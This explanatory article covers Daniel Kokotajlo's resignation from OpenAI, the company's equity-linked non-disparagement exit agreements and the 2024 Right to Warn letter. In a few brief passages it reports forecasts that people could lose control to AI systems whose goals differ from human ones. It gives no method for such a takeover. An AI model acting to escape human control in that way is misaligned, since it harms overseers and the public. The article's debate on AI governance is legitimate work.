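# Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI and the case against AI companies governing themselves

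## Why Kokotajlo resigned and what the statement claimed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, worked on the governance team of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2022 until April 2024. He resigned because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as people at all tasks. He refused to sign an exit agreement that forbade criticism of OpenAI, risking the loss of equity he had already earned. In June 2024 he helped organise an open letter asking AI companies to let their employees warn the public of danger. His case bears on whether such companies can govern themselves by setting, checking and enforcing their own safety rules, with no outside body able to compel them.

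### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab devoted to building AGI safely. By 2024, the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit subsidiary that did the commercial work. The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, meaning that investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In April 2026, Tech Brew traced this structure to Microsoft's 2019 investment. In principle, it allowed a board with a safety mission to overrule the business and even dismiss the chief executive.

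In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. The great majority of employees threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back and most of the old board was on its way out. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, attributes the staff's reaction partly to money, since their equity would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI carried on like an ordinary startup. Lawfare remarked that the safety-focused directors, not Altman, ended up losing their positions. Kokotajlo resigned five months later. He did not mention the board dispute in his public statement, so his resignation should not be read as a direct protest against it. But the dispute had shown how little the board could do against a chief executive whom the staff supported.

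OpenAI's governance team studied what rules and institutions advanced AI will need, but it did not govern the company itself. Kokotajlo's part in this work was to forecast how fast the technology would move.

OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI. Its charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Elsewhere the company has written of AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", the phrase Kokotajlo quoted in June 2024. (TIME first credited the wording to Kokotajlo, then published a correction.) Kokotajlo uses a stricter standard in his own forecasting. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) counts an AI as AGI only if it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. None of these definitions gives an exact point at which AGI arrives, which is a problem for any claim about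 how a company will behave when AGI is near.

### From 2022 to June 2024

Kokotajlo left a PhD in philosophy to work at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research organisations, before joining OpenAI in 2022. At the time, he expected AGI by about 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which collects his past forecasts.

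The fullest account of what followed is Kevin Roose's interview with Kokotajlo, which The New York Times published on 4 June 2024 and the NZ Herald reprinted. Kokotajlo told Roose that in 2023 he became worried enough to tell Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" by putting more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks and less into improving its models. He said that Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024. He wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote.

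Kokotajlo said much less publicly at first. In one sentence of his profile on LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about AI risk have long gathered, he wrote that he had quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time ...". In May he added a few comments there in reply to simeon_c, a user who wanted funders to compensate him for the equity. He said that he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined, that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company, and that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The last remark makes it less likely that he left with a particular scandal to reveal, though someone under a confidentiality agreement might well have said the same thing. He posted the fuller statement on the social media platform X on 4 June, the same day as the interview and the open letter.

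Kokotajlo's explanations for resigning differ slightly in meaning. The LessWrong sentence is only about the future. In the June statement he wrote of losing confidence in how OpenAI would behave "in its attempt to build" AGI, which includes what the company was already doing. He came closest to criticizing its present conduct in the email to his team, where he worried that they were "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". Lawfare quotes him as having "lost trust in OpenAI leadership", which is about particular people. In August 2024 he signed a letter to California's governor about SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI that OpenAI opposed. According to The Decoder, the signatories wrote that they had lost trust that OpenAI would develop its AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". He had not mentioned honesty in the April or June versions.

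### A forecast and its grounds

All the versions share a prediction about how OpenAI would behave when it was close to building AGI. Kokotajlo did not allege in his statement that OpenAI had broken a law in building its models, or that a model it released had done serious harm. He did object to a past practice, the exit agreement, but that was not why he resigned, since he encountered it only as he was leaving. The central claim is therefore hard to assess. Nobody in June 2024 could check it against documents, as they could an allegation about past conduct.

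One can still look at what the prediction rested on. Kokotajlo wrote that he joined in the hope that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, that the company "never made this pivot", and that people started to resign when they realised this. Spelled out, the argument seems to run:

1. More capable systems need more safety research.
2. OpenAI's systems became much more capable, and its safety research did not grow to match.
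3. The pressures behind this, which Kokotajlo names as profit motives and excitement about the technology, will not weaken as AGI approaches.
4. So OpenAI will probably still be neglecting safety when it matters most.

Kokotajlo argued that research was needed because scientists do not understand well how modern AI systems work inside or whether they will keep to human interests as they get smarter. These systems are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data. He described the fields that study these problems as "still in their infancy". He thought the pressures would persist because there was almost no outside oversight, which left the companies to restrain themselves.

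Kokotajlo's main factual claim is that safety research failed to keep pace, but he gave no figures for headcount, budget or share of computing power. He was in a good position to know, though readers of the statement have to take his word for it. His inference from past to future is easier to dispute. A company might reasonably postpone some safety work until it knows what the dangerous systems look like, since research on today's models may not carry over. But a company racing its competitors has most to lose by stopping just before the finish, so postponed work may never get done. I don't think either consideration is decisive on the evidence of 2024, though the second looks stronger if the race is close.

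Kokotajlo did not say what "responsibly" requires. OpenAI's charter did make one concrete promise about conduct near AGI, which was to stop competing with another company and assist it if that company came closer to building AGI safely. Tech Brew reports, from the notes of former OpenAI executive Dario Amodei, that Amodei discovered as the 2019 deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. Kokotajlo did not cite this, but it illustrates the kind of failure he was predicting, in which commercial arrangements interfere with a written commitment.

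Kokotajlo's evidence about OpenAI's conduct varies in quality. He had the conversation with Altman himself, but the public has only his side of it, and "nothing much changed" is a judgement. His report that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down is an impression, though one informed by working there. Those protocols included the deployment safety board, a joint body with Microsoft whose job was to review new models for major risks before release.

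His one detailed example was second-hand. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo said colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider release after it learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, telling The New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

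Newton wrote that anyone looking for startling allegations would be disappointed, and that the Bing story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. He allowed that the agreements OpenAI's staff had signed might explain the lack of detail. They might, but people bound by confidentiality would stay silent whether they had a great deal to tell or very little. The case for resigning does not depend on the Bing story, because the prediction rests mainly on the pivot that did not happen.

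In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told The New York Times that the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Held agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said that employees had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The week before, OpenAI had announced a new safety and security committee and said it had begun to train its next flagship model. Held mostly defended the company's record. Kokotajlo could have accepted that OpenAI's existing products were reasonably safe and still have resigned, because he was worried about much more powerful ones.

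### Why the date of AGI matters

The sooner AGI arrives, the more a lapse at OpenAI in 2023 counts as evidence of how the company will behave at the crucial time. If AGI is three years away, the same people will probably be in charge under much the same incentives, and there is hardly time to build any outside check. The company's conduct in 2023 would be weak evidence if AGI were thirty years away, because managers would have changed and legislatures would have had decades to act.

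Roose reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. The second figure includes catastrophes short of extinction, though it is often taken as a probability of extinction alone, and Roose attached no date to it. The first is consistent with Kokotajlo's own writing in February 2024, when he put the chance of AGI within about three years at 50 per cent. Roose also mentions that Kokotajlo had earlier predicted 2050. According to the AI Futures Project's record, most of the change came in 2020 and 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so confidential knowledge of the company's models cannot explain most of it.

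Kokotajlo is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo and his coauthors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Several newspapers missed the distinction and reported that they had made a confident prediction and then retreated from it.

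His dates moved later, then earlier again. In 2026 the group's updates focused on milestones short of AGI. One is the "automated coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Another is the "superhuman AI researcher", when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The August figure below comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the November figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-authored.

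| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | AGI | median 2050 |
| August 2021 | AGI | median 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | median 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | AGI | median 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | median end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
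| August 2026 | Automated coder | median November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely during 2027 |

The November change was abrupt. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4 per cent. A miss of that size is good reason to revise the model but also some reason to distrust the next version, and the group says it has not yet worked out what went wrong. The new forecast gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance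 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is much too fast. He and Kokotajlo discussed it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up AI research enormously with no more computing power and little new data. Better AIs would find better methods, which would make better AIs, and the loop would continue long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

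Kokotajlo thinks that unless something substantially slows the AI companies, people will probably lose control to AI systems whose goals are not ours. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He corrected Patel for introducing him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years.

Kokotajlo's proposals have become more drastic as his predicted dates have come closer. In June 2024 he wanted "some sort of democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" in place of a few private companies racing in secret. By November 2026 he and his co-authors were calling for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement, because they thought the companies were not on track to make an automated researcher safe. In 2024 he had predicted this only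 of OpenAI. If his dates are right, the prediction will be tested within about a year, but on Erdil's median forecast that might not happen until 2040.

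## How OpenAI's exit agreement tied vested equity to silence

Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so he could explain in public why he had lost confidence in the company. Most people who left before him seem to have signed, though they usually first saw the terms as they were leaving.

### From vesting to the exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), which were a claim on the company's future profits rather than ordinary shares. The units vested over time, meaning that employees earned the right to keep them. For many people they were worth more than the salary. Employees who leave a technology company normally keep what has vested and lose the rest. But under the papers that OpenAI's staff signed on joining, the company would cancel the vested units of anyone who left and did not sign a "general release" within 60 days.

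This looked harmless, since a general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past disputes, but departing employees received a much longer contract. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for the news site Vox that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about who might have signed the agreement, quotes some of its wording. Departing employees promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and to make no disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit. The post also interprets a clause against "interfering" with the company's investors and suppliers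 as covering almost anything that might hurt its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that this clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. He may well be right, but the ban on disparagement applies either way.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. Vox's second investigation, published on 22 May 2024, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases it reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the company's own documents allowed 60. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to review the papers. When another employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect the equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book". A week left little time to find a lawyer, who might have suggested offering a plain waiver of claims instead,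 which was arguably all that the papers employees signed on joining required.

The pressure worked even on people with no complaints. Hilton left on good terms and did not plan to criticise the company. The Decoder quotes him as saying he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". His case is a reason not to assume that everyone who signed was hiding something.

### Control over who could sell

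OpenAI could also stop former staff from selling their units. Because it is a private company, they could not sell on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale organised by the company. After one departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Vox pointed out that a company could exclude people from every sale and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

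CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that OpenAI had held three tender offers, the first in mid-2021 and the last ending in March 2024. In at least two of them, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. Someone who left with $10 million in vested units would therefore need five rounds to sell what a current employee could sell in one, and OpenAI aimed to hold only about one round a year. Former employees also usually had to wait months longer to sell.

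People who had gone to work for competitors sold their equity separately, either to OpenAI or to buyers it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to give all sellers in a tender offer the same information, which had previously included details of unfinished negotiations with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to keep a rival's employees out of the main sale. OpenAI said it made other former staff wait because it wanted to avoid holding up current employees and to learn how much they would sell before it committed to terms for anyone else. This is fairly ordinary business practice, but it still made leaving expensive.

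Former staff worried most about a clause that let OpenAI buy back their units at any time for "fair market value". When they received the units, they had reported a fair market value of $0 to the US tax authorities, and some asked whether the company could now take the units for nothing. The fear was probably overstated, because the units' value could have risen since the grant, and tender offer prices would be strong evidence that they were worth something. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never forced anyone to sell at $0.

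Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's practices were, partly because they were commenting on different ones. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" over resales but was far from the only private company to do so. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

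### Kokotajlo's choice in numbers

Kokotajlo told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he was prepared to forfeit all of it, according to the NZ Herald's reprint. He had earlier told simeon_c that it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth "at least". By these figures, the family had about $2 million in all and would have had at most $300,000 left. TIME put the equity at about $2 million, which would leave at most about $350,000. The $1.7 million figure is safer because it came from Kokotajlo. Since $1.7 million is exactly 85 per cent of $2 million, TIME's number might be the family's total wealth, though this is a guess.

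Any such figure is rough. Kokotajlo himself said it was unclear how to value the units, and their price depended on future sales that OpenAI might not let him join. He was also giving up any later growth in their value. CNBC reported a valuation of over $80 billion for the company in June 2024, and by April 2025 it had reached $300 billion, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). If his units had kept pace with the valuation, they would have been worth about $6 million by then, or somewhat less after allowing for the new investors' stakes.

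In return, he could criticise OpenAI and tell people that the exit agreement existed. His confidentiality agreement still bound him, so he could not share much of the internal evidence that might have persuaded others.

Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether he could have done more good by taking the money and giving it away. Another replied that he was a plausible candidate for a senior position in AI policy, and that nobody who had secretly promised not to criticise a leading AI company should hold one.

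Refusing to sign also left a person free to talk about the agreement, a benefit that neither of them mentioned. Those who signed could not admit that they had, so the agreement stayed secret only as long as nearly everyone signed it. According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo told Vox about the clauses, and Gretchen Krueger, another former employee, praised him for refusing.

### Exposure and reversal in May 2024

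After Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that "this statement reflects reality".

The next day Altman confirmed on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised, said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the team not noticing it sooner.

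Vox's second investigation made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter plainly telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the nondisparagement clause. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held the staff's equity. Those documents gave OpenAI broad power to take units back or block their sale. Exit papers dated as late as 29 April 2024 still had the old terms, so OpenAI may have kept using them after its team noticed the problem.

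OpenAI reversed the policy that week. It removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it also said it would release former employees from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Probably only a few senior people had a mutual clause. OpenAI then sent a memo to former staff.

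Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had known about the equity clause. His declaration supported a brief that 12 former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism, Altman told an all-staff meeting that he had not known about the clause, and Vox then published the documents with his signature. Markov concluded that Altman had "directly lied to employees" and was probably lying to them about other important matters, including how seriously OpenAI took its charter. OpenAI did not comment directly on this when Goldman asked.

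Markov's account calls for some caution because he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But a large part of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His inference goes beyond what the documents show. Altman's signature proves that he approved the terms, but executives sign many papers without reading them closely. The explanation that he missed these terms is still strained, because they were unusual and the documents governed a large part of his employees' pay. Even if it is true, nobody in OpenAI's management stopped the practice for about five years, and the company dropped it only after journalists began asking questions.

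### Whether Kokotajlo kept the equity

Kokotajlo probably kept his equity in the end, because OpenAI's promise explicitly covered people who had not signed. simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed the company to give the units back, though this is second-hand. Many accounts say that he gave up the equity, but Piper's statement that he "had to surrender" it and his own reference to "the equity I gave up" both date from before the reversal.

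The dates also help to reconcile the two sides' accounts. Kokotajlo left in April, so his 60 days would have run out between 31 May and 29 June, after OpenAI gave its first public assurance on 17 May. He could therefore have accepted the loss of his units even though OpenAI never cancelled them. His refusal is just as good evidence of how strongly he felt, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

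### What the releases changed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released from them. Its title refers to a trick for getting round secrecy orders, in which a company regularly states that it hasn't received one and stops saying so once it has. The post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

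The low count of five is only weak evidence that OpenAI had broken its word. One former employee explained that the email cancelled the nondisparagement promise but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so saying "I have been released" might have been a breach. The employee had to ask the company for permission. Most people who signed after 2019 seem to have received an email, while some who left earlier had to write to the company and ask.

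The emails made different promises. The one to this employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and held no equity, said that the company "is releasing" the recipient from the clause. Others said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. A release ends the obligation, but a statement of intent leaves OpenAI room to change its mind. A court might well hold OpenAI to a written assurance that people had relied on, but they would have to go to court to find out. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, received an informal email saying that OpenAI would release her from the main restrictions. She found its legal status unclear because the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides.

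The clause was probably unenforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering leavers what they had already earned. OpenAI could answer that staff had agreed when they joined to sign a "general release", but few people would expect that to include a lifelong ban on criticism. Barnes had legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up. This mattered less in practice because OpenAI controlled the units and their sale, so it did not need to sue anyone. A former employee would have had to sue, at great expense, to recover the money.

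Barnes thinks the clause was not the main thing keeping people quiet. It had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, which she sold in 2023, and she assumed factual criticism was still allowed. She considers confidentiality agreements more important because they already cover anything a person saw inside the company, so the nondisparagement clause adds only criticism based on public information. She also points to informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. She adds that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

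Hilton's account differs from Barnes's in that he signed purely to protect his equity, but Barnes was explaining why people stay silent, not why they sign. Her argument is persuasive about people whose criticism depends on internal evidence, but it fits Kokotajlo less well. His main public statement in April was that he had lost confidence in OpenAI. This revealed no secrets, but the exit agreement would probably have forbidden it.

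### The terms for people leaving in 2026

Under the policy OpenAI announced in 2024, departing employees keep their vested equity without having to promise not to criticise the company. In June 2024 OpenAI also told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers, Fortune (2024) reported that December. Earlier rules had penalised people who joined competitors. The sums have grown a good deal since then. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that current and former employees planned to take part in that sale. Each person could sell up to $30 million in the October 2025 round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

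Equal access is a policy that OpenAI could change. In its May 2024 statement, OpenAI did not mention its discretion over who may sell units or its right to buy them back.

People who leave OpenAI may still be unable to sell their shares. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 after eight months, holding about $700,000 in shares. In *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), he said he could not legally sell them until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period, the lock-up, had passed. The morning after he left, he announced that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that his former colleagues should sell if they could, a statement that might have put his equity at risk under the old agreement.

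Confidentiality is still in dispute at OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, while they said it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

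## The Right to Warn letter and what became of its four demands

OpenAI dropped the nondisparagement clause in May 2024, but its current and former staff were still bound by confidentiality agreements. On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking the whole industry to loosen both kinds of restriction.

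### The reasoning and the signatories

The signatories first pointed out that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders cannot see about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public. The signatories did not expect all of them to share it voluntarily, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", a phrase that fits OpenAI's nonprofit board well, would change this.

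That left the staff, who knew about the risks and might be willing to talk. But their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company, which might itself be failing to act.

Whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, but only when government employees make them. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of lawbreaking.

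Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left the company and signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. The remaining two signatories came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Ramana Kumar was a former employee, while Neel Nanda still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The eminent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

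Nanda was thus the only signatory who gave his name while still working at one of the companies. He wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about at either of his employers, and that he wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared retaliation. The letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues shared their worries, since its 13 signatories were a small fraction of the people who had worked at these companies.

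### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to the following, in summary:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
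3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Even with a ban on gagging clauses, Kokotajlo would have needed the anonymous channel to describe confidential things he had seen at OpenAI or, as a last resort, the protection for going public.

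Under the fourth principle, once an adequate channel to the board, regulators and outside experts exists, staff should use it first and go public only if it fails. Until then they are free to go straight to the public, though they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company that didn't want its engineers talking to journalists could therefore make this much less likely by building a good channel. Saunders and Ziegler both said the point of the letter was to get such a procedure built and used.

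Suppose a company has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and an engineer discovers that it skipped the test to meet a launch date. Under a typical confidentiality agreement in 2024, the engineer could complain to managers, who may have made the decision themselves. Telling a newspaper would break the agreement, and whistleblower law would probably not help because skipping the test broke no law.

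If the company had adopted the four principles and built the channel, the engineer would report the missing test anonymously to the board, a regulator and an outside body of experts. The board might then order the test, which would resolve the matter. If nobody acted, the engineer could tell the public that the company had skipped the test, and the company could not punish the engineer for doing so. The engineer should not also publish the model's code, because that would be unnecessary. If the company had never built a channel, the engineer could go to the newspaper at once.

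The signatories did not say who decides whether a channel is "adequate" or when it has "failed". If the board investigated and concluded that an older test was good enough, the engineer and the board could disagree about whether the process had failed.

### The dispute over confidential information

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections should exist in some form, but he called the letter's version "obviously crazy". He thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit, and that confidential information from a leading AI lab could be dangerous in itself. He believed it would have been enough to ask for a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

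This overlooks that the fourth principle leaves employees free to disclose only until a good channel exists. Achiam's charge is fairer for that period, because the fourth principle, unlike the third, has no exception for trade secrets. The only restraint on an employee without a channel is the request to avoid unnecessary disclosure.

Hilton argued that the narrower request was not enough because the public relies on AI companies' voluntary commitments and has no good way to tell whether the companies are keeping them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing whether new models could cause severe harm. He thought it was well drafted, but that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time, and that an employee who saw OpenAI break a commitment could report it only to OpenAI. In the case of the skipped test, Achiam's version would let the engineer express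 worry but not say what had happened. Hilton's argument is strong, but it mainly supports letting someone outside the company, not necessarily the general public, receive confidential reports.

Achiam also worried about trust. He wrote that staff had long been free to talk publicly about catastrophic risks, with the support of the labs' leaders, provided that they never shared confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to expose a launch, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, disagreed, citing her own experience. Colleagues had asked for her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might cause a delay, because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Askell was describing objections raised inside a company, whereas Achiam feared disclosures outside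 it, so her reply answers only part of his concern.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he doubted that companies would really adopt a culture of open criticism. He rejected the fourth as written, arguing that companies could not credibly promise not to retaliate and that the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking and expect people to break it only in an extreme case and accept the consequences. He would still protect them from lawsuits and blacklisting, and he wanted a regulator that could hear their concerns in confidence.

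Making people give up money to disclose a concern discourages frivolous disclosures, but it also silences people with serious concerns who cannot afford the loss. The exit agreement had already shown that few would risk their savings as Kokotajlo did. The regulator seems the better part of Mowshowitz's proposal, because the employee Hilton described could report concerns to it without the public leaks that Achiam feared.

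### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already tried going to OpenAI's board. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Citing a person with knowledge of the matter, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher over alleged leaks.

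Aschenbrenner said on Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, especially China's, from stealing its models and methods. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the company gave him an official warning for doing so. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, someone told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

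He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, but he said the line reflected the team's published aims. He also said he had turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because it was tied to the exit papers.

This is his account, and OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If he is right, raising a concern with the board was not safe. His case also helps explain why the signatories wanted anonymity, though it might not have protected him. A detailed memo on a company's security can reveal who wrote it even if it is unsigned, especially if that person has been making the same complaint for months.

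### New laws and proposals

The first attempt to use the law after the letter relied on existing rules. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who report to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. But the SEC's role is to protect investors, so the engineer with the skipped test could complain to it only by arguing that the company had misled investors.

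The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would fill more of the gap. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the bill in May 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to do so. Former employees and contractors would have the same protection, and no contract could waive it.

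An employee who won a case under the bill would get the job back, with double back pay and damages. The bill uses the same burden of proof as a law for airline workers. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the firing, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. This could matter a good deal, because an employer can nearly always give some other reason for a dismissal.

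The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with authority to act, but not those who go to journalists or private safety organisations. It would therefore cover much of what the signatories wanted from a channel to regulators, but not their last resort of going public.

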